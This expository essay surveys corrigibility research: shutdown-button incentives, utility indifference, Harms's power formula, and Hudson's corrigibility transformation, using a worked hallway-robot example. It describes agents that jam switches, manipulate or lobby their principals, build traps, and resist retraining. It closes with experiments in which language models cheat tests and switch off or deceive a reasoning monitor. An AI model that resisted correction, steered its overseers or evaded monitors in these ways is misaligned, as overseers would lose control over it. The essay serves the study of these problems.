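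The other part is about intelligence. Solving hard problems means finding unanticipated strategies and ways round obstacles, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that the thinking that gets round a technical obstacle will also get round a programmer's safeguards. This is why they call corrigibility "anti-natural". Developers could try to make exceptions for when they step in, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect such exceptions to be fragile. They think trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil one or the other.

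Yudkowsky and Soares's test case is an AI with a button that switches it from one utility function, U1, to another, U2. While running U1, the AI judges the future by U1, so if it reads about the button in its documentation, it will try to stop people from pressing it, and if it can edit its own code, it will delete the part that makes the switch. This is the blocking calculation, with R as U1 and L as U2. MIRI was looking for a design that would leave the button alone, preserve the code behind it, and put the same button into any new AI it built. The search led to a formal model of a shutdown button in 2015 and to workshops with mathematicians, but nobody found a design that Yudkowsky and Soares considered really good. They add that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. The failure is therefore evidence that the problem has no easy solution, but it doesn't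 prove that a solution is impossible.

### Coherence and the authority of today's order

The blocking calculation requires surprisingly little coherence. If the robot had the fruit agent's cyclic preferences and couldn't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album, it could no longer be represented as an expected-utility maximizer over all its possible choices. But it would still want the right end, and it would still rather give up 2 units than take an even chance of ending up on the left, so it would still jam the switch. If jamming required giving up nothing, the robot would hardly need to weigh probabilities, because jamming would give it the right end whether or not the principal wanted a change, and leaving the switch alone would not.

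A second robot satisfies the same axioms but judges the future differently. Under R, it values a trip made under L by the L ranking. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5, more than the 7 it would get by giving up 2 units to jam the switch. This robot therefore leaves the switch alone, and it is just as coherent as the first one.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that today's order has authority over what happens after tomorrow's order is given. This is plainly right for some goals, as the murder pill shows. But Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the pill with an old joke about someone who is glad not to like spinach, because if they liked it they would eat it, and they can't stand it. The joke works because the only thing wrong with eating spinach is not liking it. A person who disliked spinach would have no deep reason to refuse a pill that made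 it taste good.

A change of order could resemble either of these. It is like the murder pill if the robot wants the right end for its own sake, and more like coming to enjoy spinach if the robot wants the right end only because the principal has asked for it. The two robots behave identically until the order changes or they get a chance to prevent the change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce imitations of corrigibility that look right in tests and fail once a system becomes more capable. This is a serious worry about what training produces, but coherence theorems have little bearing on it.

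A commenter on the post suggested that wording a goal differently could solve the problem, since an AI told to make paperclips "while that's your goal" would have less reason to resist a change. This does not work by itself in the hallway. A robot that values the right end only while order R is in force still gets nothing from the left end after order L, so leaving the switch alone is still worth 2.5 and jamming it 7. The result changed in the calculation above because the robot also valued carrying out order L.

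Coherence is more relevant to MIRI's requirement that a design be dynamically consistent. The naive robot, which defers to its principal, fails this requirement. Money-pump arguments cannot justify the requirement here, because they hold preferences fixed. A more practical reason for the requirement is that a capable robot will probably notice that it keeps abandoning its plans and start to allow for this. That takes foresight, which an agent can have whether or not it satisfies the axioms.

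Much of the discussion under the post nevertheless concerned expected utility theory. Jan Kulveit called it a dead end for this problem because it doesn't describe humans, companies or language models well. It would also suggest that evidence changes only what intelligent people believe, never what they want. One commenter replied that it is still the best available theory of rational agents, and that one wouldn't reject Newton's theory of gravity because it has flaws. Another answered that we know where Newton's theory fails but have no comparable guide to where utility theory does.

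Kulveit may be right about the theory, but the hallway example suggests that replacing it would not remove the incentive to block. Another participant made roughly this point, doubting that a capable model would be corrigible just because it did not mind being money-pumped. Max Harms, who has written at length about corrigibility, accepts expected utility theory and thinks it is compatible with an AI whose only ultimate goal is to be corrigible. Harms agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that corrigibility conflicts with drives that are useful for most goals, but thinks that a partly corrigible AI might also tend to become more corrigible. Harms does not know which tendency is stronger and sees no reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to be confident that it is the first. Another commenter objected that giving an AI the goal of being corrigible is the hardest part, because a system with some other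 goal could behave just as well during testing.

Harms and MIRI thus disagree mainly about which goals training can instil. The goal itself also has a problem, at least in the simple form where the robot scores each trip by the order in force at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI of this kind will favour whichever order is easier to satisfy. In the hallway, the robot would favour order R, which nets it 9 units, over order L, which nets it 6.

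## A robot whose fixed aim is to obey

A robot that judges each trip by the order in force at the time is an obedience-valuing agent. It has one unchanging preference, which is for its actions to match its orders. We can write this preference as a single utility function u(c, x), where c is the order and x is what the robot does. If the order arrives before the robot leaves the middle of the hallway, the function has four values.

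| | Goes right | Goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Order R | 9 | −4 |
| Order L | −1 | 6 |

Each row of the table is a conditional preference, a ranking that holds given a particular order. The obedience-valuing robot always has all of these conditional preferences, while an order-tracking robot has only the ranking that matches its current order.

This robot satisfies all four axioms, since it ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "left under L" by expected utility. Flipping the switch moves the robot to the other row of the table without changing the table, just as a change in the weather doesn't change the preferences of someone who wants an umbrella only when it rains. The robot can plan at the start to go right under R and left under L, and it will still agree with that plan whichever order arrives, so naive, sophisticated and resolute versions would all behave the same way.

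Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a prize depends on the state in which someone receives it. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (2016) describe a decision-maker who has preferences over acts, which give different prizes in different states, and also over lotteries whose outcomes are pairs of a state and a prize, such as "rain, with an umbrella". They prove that expected utility with a state-dependent utility function u represents these preferences exactly when both sets of preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and agree with each other within each state.

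Most people rarely need the second set, because they can't choose the weather. For the robot, the second set includes the comparison between obeying R and obeying L. Obeying R scores higher in the table, 9 to 6, but those scores assume that matching either order is worth 10, which the principal never said.

### What obedience does not reveal

Let P(c) be the probability of order c, and let x(a, c) be what happens if the robot adopts plan a and order c arrives. The plan's expected utility is

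EU(a) = Σ P(c) × u(c, x(a, c))

Now add a constant k(c) to every number in the row for order c. The constants can differ from row to row. The new expected utility is

EU(a) + Σ P(c) × k(c)

If the robot cannot affect which order arrives, the second term is the same for every plan, so the constants never change a choice. If it can, P(c) becomes P(c | a), the probability of the order given the plan, and the second term varies. With two orders, the constants shift the comparison between plan a and plan b by

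[P(L | a) − P(L | b)] × [k(L) − k(R)]

So the constants matter whenever one plan makes order L more likely than another plan does, and they then determine which order the robot wants to receive.

Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show how such constants can mislead an employer. A concert producer hires an advertising agent, who can run a narrow or a wide campaign. After a narrow campaign, low, moderate and high sales are equally likely, and bring in $30, $100 and $200. A wide campaign rules out low sales and leaves the other two equally likely, but the effort lowers the agent's utility by 3 units instead of 1. The producer cannot see which campaign the agent runs. From the agent's choices among bets, the producer has correctly inferred the agent's probabilities and the utility of pay, which is √w for w dollars. But the agent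 is also envious, and gets 1 extra unit of utility when sales are moderate and 2 when they are low. The producer cannot learn this from the agent's choices among bets, because the agent gets the extra units regardless of the bet.

The producer offers $36 if sales are moderate or high and nothing if they are low.

| Campaign | Agent's utility, as the producer sees it | Agent's actual utility |
|---|---|---|
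| Narrow | 3 | 4 |
| Wide | 3 | 3.5 |

The producer thinks the agent is only just willing to run the wide campaign, but the agent runs the narrow one, and the producer makes $86 on average instead of $114. Paying the agent $56.25 would outweigh the envy, but at that price the producer would do better asking for the narrow campaign.

Economists call this moral hazard. Dreze's *Espérance morale avec risque moral* defines it as a situation where the decision-maker picks an act together with an unobserved strategy that can influence events. A survey by Dreze and Rustichini contrasts it with "games against nature", in which the decision-maker cannot influence events and choices do not reveal subjective probabilities. Part of the difficulty in such games is that someone can multiply a row by a constant as well as add a constant to it. Suppose the robot accepts bets at even odds on whether its next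 order will be L. It may think L has a chance of 1/2 and care equally about units under either order, or it may think L has a chance of 1/3 and care twice as much about units under L.

According to Dreze and Rustichini, one can separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities only as far as the decision-maker can influence the state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes this limit, because some agents that do not maximize expected utility can reveal their beliefs without influencing the state. But Baccelli agrees that the problem remains for expected-utility maximizers, and the hallway robot is one.

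A principal who tests the robot only with the switch out of reach therefore learns nothing about k(c), however long the tests go on. To learn about k(c), the principal would have to give the robot some influence over its orders and watch how it used that influence.

### Listening and steering

Suppose again that the principal is as likely to want L as R, and leave the constants at zero.

| Plan | If the principal wants R | If the principal wants L | Average |
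|---|---|---|---|
| Listen and obey | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Stop listening and go right | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Stop listening and go left | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Persuade the principal to order R, then obey | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Refusing to hear new orders is worth at most 4 to the robot, so it listens. It would give up to 3.5 units to repair a broken receiver, whereas an order-tracking robot under R would give up to 6.5 to block a new order. Constants don't affect this robot's choice, because they add the same amount to all three plans that leave the principal's choice alone. It therefore has no motive to stop listening, whatever its cross-order comparison is.

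Steering, which means influencing which order the principal gives, does depend on that comparison. Securing order R raises the robot's average from 7.5 to 9, so the robot would give up as much as 1.5 units to do it. If the designers had added 100 to both numbers in the L row, securing order L would raise the average from 57.5 to 106, so the robot would give up as much as 48.5 units to secure it.

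The robot could steer the principal without lying, by mentioning that going left takes 3 more units, and the principal might be glad to know. But it would gain just as much by exaggerating the slope. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The hallway robot follows instructions, but its aim gives it no reason to avoid inappropriately influencing the principal.

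The result about listening also depends on what counts as an order. The figure of 4 assumes that order L is in force even if the robot never hears it. If the robot's utility function instead treats the switch's reading as the order, jamming the switch at R makes R the order, and the robot will do this for any fee below 1.5 units. It left the switch alone earlier only because the fee was 2. The designers can avoid this by defining the order as what the principal decides to command, because a robot that jams the switch at R then goes the wrong way whenever the principal wants L. But the robot can still gain by changing what the principal decides.

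### Preferences about more than the end result

The robot aims to obey at every step, and a ranking of final outcomes usually cannot express that aim. Turner's example of the three places showed the same difficulty. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) suspects that preferences purely about future states are fundamentally at odds with corrigibility. But Byrnes also thinks that an AI with no preferences about the future would be too weak to do the work people need from it, such as original research. Byrnes therefore proposes building an AI that has preferences about future states and also preferences about other things.

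In the sketch, an AI scores each plan it considers on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. A plan to take power now and hand it back much later would score badly on the second idea, because humans would *ultimately wind up* in control but would not *remain* in control. The AI would also give a low score to a plan to rewrite itself so that it no longer cared about human control, or to build a successor that did not care.

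Byrnes expects an AI like this to make fewer paperclips than one that cares only about paperclips, but doesn't think this makes it incapable. Humans also care about more than future states, and they have invented rocket engines. Byrnes sees two hard problems as still open, which are how the AI should learn a concept like "in control" and what it should do in strange situations where the concept breaks down. Mistakes about control are more serious if the AI uses a weighted average. Suppose it scores each plan from 0 to 1 on control and on paperclips, and weights the two equally. A plan that scores 1 for control and 0.3 for paperclips averages 0.65. If the AI wrongly gives a takeover 0.4 for control, and the takeover scores 1 for paperclips, it averages 0.7, so the AI chooses the takeover.

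Some readers objected that control depends on more than what actually happens. One commenter argued that you can turn off an AI only if it would turn off when you wanted it to, even if you never do. Byrnes answered with a ranking in which the best outcome was that nobody pressed the off switch, the next best was that someone pressed it and the AI turned off, and the worst was that someone pressed it and the AI stayed on. The commenter pointed out that an AI with this ranking has a reason to manipulate people or force them not to press the switch. The ranking only requires the press and the shutdown to occur together, whereas people want the press to cause the shutdown.

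This is the same problem as with k(c). The ranking within the "pressed" row is right, since the AI prefers to turn off. But the AI's reason to interfere comes from comparing that row with the "not pressed" row.

Byrnes replied that one could instead score whole histories by how corrigible the AI was in them, and give low scores to histories that contain manipulation. The commenter accepted that this would be a preference about what happens, but worried that it was circular, because the history includes the AI's own reasoning. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring history and then acts it out is not doing quite what the AI in that history does. Another commenter pointed out that earlier formal work on corrigibility had already used utility functions over histories, so a restriction to future states cannot explain why that work fell short.

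One can apply the commenter's idea to the hallway example by replacing P(c | a) with fixed weights q(c) that the robot can't change, where c is now what the principal wants to order. The robot then scores each plan by averaging how it would turn out for a principal who wanted R and for one who wanted L. Getting the principal to say "R" whatever the principal wants scores only 4, because a principal who wanted L would end up with −1. The constants no longer matter, since they add the same total to every plan. But such a robot needs to know what the principal wants independently of what the principal says, and if it knows that, it may have no reason to wait for an order.

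### Satisfying inferred wishes

Some designs make the AI try to do what people want from the beginning, and treat their orders as evidence about that. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an AI would let a person switch it off. A robot has thought of an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

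Suppose the hallway robot proposes to go right. This is worth 9 if the principal wants the right end and −1 if the principal wants the left, and the robot considers these equally likely. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 4.5, because the principal will press the switch in exactly the case where going right would be a mistake. In general, if the human always chooses correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

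Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first quantity is how much better waiting is than switching off, and the second is how much better it is than acting at once. Here they are 4.5 and 0.5, so Δ is 0.5. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The robot waits because the human's decision is evidence about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of what the principal wants. If the robot is 99% sure that the principal wants the right end, waiting gains it only 0.01 units.

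Even a small rate of human error can remove the robot's incentive to wait. Suppose the principal makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever end they want. With even odds between the two ends, waiting is worth 4.5 − 5e, so the robot waits only if the principal errs less than 10% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that it should go right, it waits only if the principal errs in fewer than about one decision in 900. A robot that is completely certain of U waits only if it thinks the human will choose perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always consider this a flaw. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

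A robot that values obedience follows an order whether or not the order changes its beliefs. If the principal orders L by mistake, the robot still goes left, because the order itself makes going left the outcome it prefers. A robot that acts on what it infers the principal wants goes right if it is sure enough that the order was a mistake. Obedience therefore leads to a worse result when the principal gives a mistaken order, but a better one when the robot has misjudged the principal.

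Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why uncertainty about what people want may not keep an AI deferential for long. In its example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that its programmers know which. It starts to maximize the first. When it sees the programmers walking towards the shutdown button, it concludes that the first was wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

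Suppose that a compromise between the remaining two functions would score 4 on the correct one, and that the programmers would score 6 on it without the AI. The AI would then rather shut down than compromise. But if it could score 9 once it knew which function was correct, its best plan would be to avoid being shut down, study the programmers until it knew, and then maximize the function it had identified.

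It is hard to remove this option without also removing the reason to defer. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour depends on which function is correct, so it can learn which one is correct by watching them. If it thought their behaviour revealed nothing about this, it would have no reason to trust them with the decision. According to Arbital, an AI that can foresee where its learning will lead has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

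This would do little harm if the AI learned the right utility function, and people would then hardly need corrigibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a human may know facts that the robot does not, so even a robot that knew exactly what the human valued would have some reason to listen. The danger is that an AI whose starting assumptions lead it to the wrong utility function could take people's protests into account and still conclude that it should carry on.

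### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms wants an AI to keep following its principal's instructions even if it already knows what the principal would like. In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only ultimate goal. According to Harms, a single, fairly simple property underlies obedience, transparency, caution and willingness to be shut down, and training should aim at that property alone. If an AI also wants something else for its own sake, it may sacrifice corrigibility to get it, as Byrnes's paperclip maker might. Other useful aims can come from the principal's instructions.

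Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, apply the idea to large AI models. They describe the goal as empowering the principal to guide, correct and control the AI. In one of their examples, the principal says to throw away all the food in the pantry. An AI that instead donates the unexpired cans to a food bank is not being corrigible, because it is serving some other aim. But the goal is broader than obedience. In another example, an AI that finds the refrigerator door open and has no instructions about it should probably close it and tell the principal, who can still let the food get warm later but cannot reverse spoilage.

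Harms also tried to write a formula for the principal's power. The idea was that you have power to the extent that acting on your values makes things go better, by your values, than acting on someone else's would. The formula draws two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution Q and compares two imagined outcomes.

- For outcome d, the principal acts as someone with values v would, but the rest of the world, including the AI, responds as if the principal's real values were v′.
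- For outcome d′, the principal both acts on v′ and really has values v′.

Power is the average of v(d) minus the average of v(d′). Both outcomes get their score from v.

The mismatch in d is meant to make the principal's actions matter. In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, she gets 70 on average. If her orders reflected randomly chosen values instead, she would get about 13, so her power is the difference, about 57. If the servants ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite, she gets 80, but her power is 0 because her orders don't affect what she gets.

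Suppose that, in the hallway, Q gives equal weight to a principal who wants the right end and one who wants the left. Suppose also that what the principal says always reveals the values they are acting on, and that the robot can also tell what the principal really wants. Finally, suppose the robot can wreck the hallway, which is worth −100 to either principal.

| Robot's policy | Average of v(d) | Average of v(d′) | Power |
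|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the principal says | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Do what the principal wants, whatever they say | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Go right whatever happens | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wreck the hallway if words match wants, otherwise do what the principal says | −46.25 | −100 | 53.75 |

The scores in the first three rows are what Harms intended. Obeying scores highest, and mind-reading and ignoring orders both score zero. Getting the principal to say "R" regardless of what they want also scores zero, because the robot then always goes right.

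The last row shows the flaw, which Harms published in November 2025. In d′ the principal's words always match their wants, so under this policy d′ is always a disaster. The formula subtracts the value of d′, so the worse the disaster, the higher the score. In d, v and v′ differ half the time in this example, and the robot then does as the principal says. When v and v′ are the same, d and d′ are also the same and cancel out, so the disaster doesn't lower the score. But real principals usually say what they want, so in actual use the robot would nearly always wreck the hallway.

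Harms had reasoned that the AI could not do much damage in d′ without also damaging d, but had missed that the AI could tell the two cases apart by checking whether what the principal said matched what the principal wanted. None of the other researchers who read the work seems to have noticed this either. In 2024 Harms had warned against making the formula central to any training process. Even so, a few months before the flaw became known, Potham and Harms listed reinforcement learning on a formal measure of corrigibility among the methods to try.

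The obvious repair is to drop the subtraction and maximize the average of v(d) alone. This works in the hallway, where obeying scores 7.5, going right regardless scores 4, and wrecking the hallway scores −46.25. The result is the fixed-weight score from before, with Q supplying the weights, so the robot gains nothing by changing which order it gets. Harms still saw a problem. If the principal's words are ambiguous, the AI will tend to serve whatever values are most typical under Q, which might mean gathering power until the principal clarifies.

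The repair also does not solve two older problems. First, averaging over different values requires a common scale, and Harms created one by giving every set of values the same maximum and minimum, which is a cross-order comparison chosen by the designer. Second, because Q is fixed, the AI has no reason to avoid changing what the principal wants. Harms had tried to discourage this with a separate factor that compared the principal's values with what they would have been had the AI done nothing, but admitted that this factor would penalize an AI even for discussing the history of philosophy.

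Harms has since recommended discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale, and is now less hopeful that nearly corrigible systems would help to correct themselves. But Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values. The formula's failure shows how easily a measure can look right in simple cases and still reward a catastrophe, but not that the goal itself is incoherent.

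## Robots designed to have nothing to gain from a change of orders

The obedience-valuing robot has a motive to steer its principal because order R is worth 9 units to it and order L only 6. Its designers could remove the motive by adding 3 to its score whenever order L arrives. The robot would then expect 9 units under either order, so it would gain nothing from blocking or steering. Its preferences would still be complete, whereas some other designs leave the comparison between orders undefined. The main difficulty is setting the added amount correctly and keeping it correct.

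### A shutdown button with a payoff

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied this problem for the simplest kind of order, a command to shut down. In their model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores the result if they don't press the button, and another, U_S, scores it if they do. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine the two into one function that would make the agent shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause a button press, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue U_N.

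Suppose the hallway robot can get 9 units if it keeps running, and gets c units if it shuts down after a press. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to a press. It can give up F units to either guarantee or prevent the press.

| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4.5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent the press | 9 − F |
| Cause the press | c − F |

The robot prevents the press if the payoff c is below 9 − 2F and causes it if c is above 9 + 2F. With a fee F of 2 units, any payoff between 5 and 13 is safe, but a fee of 0.1 shrinks the safe range to between 8.8 and 9.2. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that too low a payoff gives the agent a reason to prevent the press and too high a payoff gives it a reason to cause one. The second problem could be more dangerous, because an agent that wanted to be shut down but could not reach the button might do harm on purpose to get its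 programmers to press it.

A bonus that was set correctly can later become wrong. Suppose the trip left starts using 6 units instead of 4, while the bonus for order L stays at 3. Order L is now worth 4 + 3 = 7. If the two orders are equally likely, the robot expects 8 units if it leaves the principal alone and 9 if it secures order R, so it again gains 1 unit by steering the principal.

### A bonus that the robot works out for itself

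Utility indifference, a technique due to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, replaces the fixed payoff with a correction that depends on what the agent has done. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The term f gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, minus the utility it expects with the press. In the hallway example, with order L in place of the press, f is 9 − 6 = 3. If the trip left gets longer, f automatically rises to 9 − 4 = 5. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent compensated this way will not give up anything to change the probability of a press.

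Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested corrections of this kind in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. People press the button after the sixth time step unless the agent spends some of its capacity on lobbying them. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay, and if its lobbying was effective enough, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step lifetime. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one. When the agent instead computed a correction at the moment of the press, it didn't lobby, however effective lobbying would have been.

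In a second paper, Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extended the method from a single button to any change of reward function. Holtman's balancing term is

V_old(s) − V_new(s)

where V_old(s) is what the agent could expect from the present state s by pursuing the old reward function, scored by that function, and V_new(s) is the same for the new one. A change from R to L adds 3 to the hallway robot's score, and a change back subtracts 3. If the principal changes their mind ten times before the robot sets off, it still ends with 9.

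Holtman proves that this agent always chooses the action it would choose if its current reward function were never going to change. The principal loses something by this, because the agent does not prepare for changes it can foresee. Holtman's factory agent can predict exactly when people will press the button, but in the last step before the press it still builds an improvement to the petrol line that it will never use. A hallway robot that knows order L will come just after it sets off will also not wait for it. Turning round reduces what the trip yields from 6 units to 5, but the balancing term rises from 3 to 4, so the robot's total is still 9.

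### Broken switches and free interference

Soares and colleagues count repairing broken safety measures, or at least reporting them, as part of corrigibility. Their indifferent agent won't do either if it takes any effort. Suppose the hallway robot's receiver breaks, and its score depends on the principal's command whether or not the robot receives it. Under order L the robot will go right by mistake and get −1. But f rises to 9 − (−1) = 10, which brings the total back to 9. The robot therefore gains nothing from the repair, whereas the obedience-valuing robot would have given up 3.5 units for it.

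A fixed bonus of 3 would not have this fault. It is one of the constants k(c), which do not affect the robot's reason to listen, so the repair would still be worth 3.5 units. The designers have to choose between a fixed bonus that goes out of date and a recalculated one that makes up for every failure to obey, including failures the robot could have prevented. In the main example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site will not go to the slightest trouble to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button.

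Holtman's correction solves part of this problem, because the amount it subtracts is what an unaltered agent would achieve under the new order. If the robot rewrote its own L ranking so that it would go right under L, it would get −1 by the original ranking and still only 3 from the correction. It therefore has a reason to keep the ranking intact, but it has no similar reason to look after its equipment. In one simulation, the agent could prevent a fault that will leave the factory unable to build electric cars by building one petrol car fewer, but it doesn't. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which the agent could achieve too little after a press, and the agent then prevents the fault.

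Indifference also does not rule out interference that has no downside for the agent. When disabling the button left car production unchanged, Holtman's agent was indifferent between disabling it and leaving it alone. When disabling or pressing the button raised that step's production by 1%, the agent did one or the other. Holtman therefore recommends making interference require substantial effort. For example, a remote centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat a missing signal as a button press. To fake the permission, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

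Soares and colleagues' correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average of U_N over cases without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. Holtman's correction avoids this because it is calculated from the situation at the moment of the press, when the coin has already landed.

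But Holtman's subtraction created a loophole much like the one in Harms's formula for the principal's power. The amount subtracted is what an imagined agent with only the new reward function would achieve, so the real agent can gain by building a trap that would stop the imagined agent but not itself. In the hallway, a trap that held the imagined robot to 0 would raise the correction from 3 to 9 and the real robot's total to 15. Holtman found the problem when a proof failed without the assumption that the world affects both agents in the same way. A revised correction fixes it by making the imagined agent indistinguishable from the real one, so that no trap could stop only the imagined agent.

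### Selling half the hallway

None of these faults violates an axiom. The compensated robot ranks every pair of prospects, and one fixed formula gives its score. Even so, a stranger could take units from it. Suppose the stranger offers 0.1 units for permission to heap gravel on the left half of the hallway, which would make the trip left use 9 units instead of 4. The robot accepts because it ends with 9.1 whether or not order L comes. If the order comes, the robot gets 1 from the trip, 8 from the correction and 0.1 from the stranger. Once order L is in force, the correction is fixed and clearing the gravel would save the robot 5 units, so the stranger can demand almost 5 to clear it.

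The correction makes up the difference, so the robot loses nothing by its own utility function and this is not a money pump. The principal does lose, because the correction changes only the robot's utility and cannot move the robot down the hallway. A design can therefore be coherent and still lose nearly everything the principal wanted from order L.

If someone offered to remove the correction, the robot would judge the offer by its present function, which treats steering as wasted effort. Suppose steering uses 1 unit. Without the correction, the robot would spend that unit, because securing order R would be worth 1.5. It would then end with 8 instead of 9 by its present function, so it will refuse to give up the correction for nothing but will accept any bribe above 1 unit. Similarly, Holtman's factory agent refused a bribe of 4 petrol cars but accepted one of 6, and then began to lobby.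 When a penalty of 10,000 was added for altering its own reward function, the agent required a bribe of about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns against making the penalty too large, because the agent would then put great effort into guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites, and would give in to anyone who threatened to alter it.

### Scoring actions as if the robot would refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a four-step method that turns almost any goal into a corrigible one without balancing one order against another.

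1. With every action, give the agent a free choice to accept or refuse any new order that arrives while it is acting.
2. For each action, predict the total reward it would bring under the original goal if the agent refused.
3. Reward the agent with that prediction as soon as it selects the action, whether or not it chose to refuse, and make this the only reward it cares about.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, if it chose to accept.

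If G is the original goal and Q_G(s, a, refuse) is the prediction for action a in state s, the new reward is Q_G(s, a, refuse) for refusing and Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δ for accepting. Suppose the hallway robot is under order R and has an even chance of getting order L, the fee for jamming the switch is 2 units, and δ is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
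|---|---|---|
| Go right, refuse a new order | 9 | 9 |
| Go right, accept a new order | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Jam the switch and go right, refuse | 7 | 7 |
| Jam the switch and go right, accept | 7 | 7.1 |

Because the robot can refuse a new order without penalty, it has no reason to jam. Even a robot that wanted to keep order R would rather refuse than give up 2 units by jamming. The bonus then makes the robot accept the new order, and it can be tiny because the robot is otherwise indifferent between accepting and refusing. Rewarding obedience directly is riskier. In Hudson's illustration, an agent that gets a large reward for shutting down repeatedly crosses a tile that triggers shutdown requests.

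Hudson's main theorem applies to any "basic" goal, meaning one under which it doesn't matter in itself which goal the agent has. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were sure to survive every update sent through the approved channels. The transformed goal is always corrigible in this sense. Under one more condition, an agent with the transformed goal also does as well by the original goal, up to the first request for an update, as an agent that still had the original goal. The condition is that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has, except that the transformed goal may be somewhat more likely to survive. This condition can fail, because people may treat an agent differently if they know what it wants. Hudson expects them to be more cooperative with a corrigible one.

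Compensation still has some faults. Hudson notes that the transformation does not discourage jamming that leaves the robot's score unchanged, and so advises designers to make disruption lower the score at least slightly. The robot also has no reason to repair a broken switch, since its score is calculated as if it would refuse the order anyway. To stop the agent from building incorrigible helpers, Hudson adds a penalty for actions that create them, but this requires a list of those actions. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

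### Gridworlds and language models

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that moved around a grid. In one task, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent had pressed a button to disable that tile. One tile stood for an approved shutdown channel and the other for an unapproved one, so the agent was supposed to disable only the second. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. When both tiles were active, agents with the transformed goal accepted an approved shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum of 90%, compared with 6% for agents with ordinary training. When both tiles were off, all the agents with the transformed goal reached the target.

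Hudson's agents that could not refuse show why being able to refuse freely matters. In this setting, they never accepted an approved shutdown, and they disabled the approved channel in 62.5% of runs. A large reward for shutting down did not help much either. Only 9% accepted, and the reward did not produce the shutdown-seeking behaviour that Hudson had predicted in theory.

In the other grid task, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that would make them collect only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused the update about 95% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted it 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how plentiful fruit was. Agents that could not refuse mostly avoided the fruit that triggered updates, picking an average of 0.33 where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. A large reward for updates worked almost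 as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

Hudson also gave 64 coding tasks to three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models could pass the tests only by cheating, and the prompt told them to. A second model monitored their reasoning, and they knew it would stop their code from running if it noticed the cheating. In some trials they could also switch the monitor off.

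| Average over three models | Told to pass the tests without getting caught | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Switched off the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

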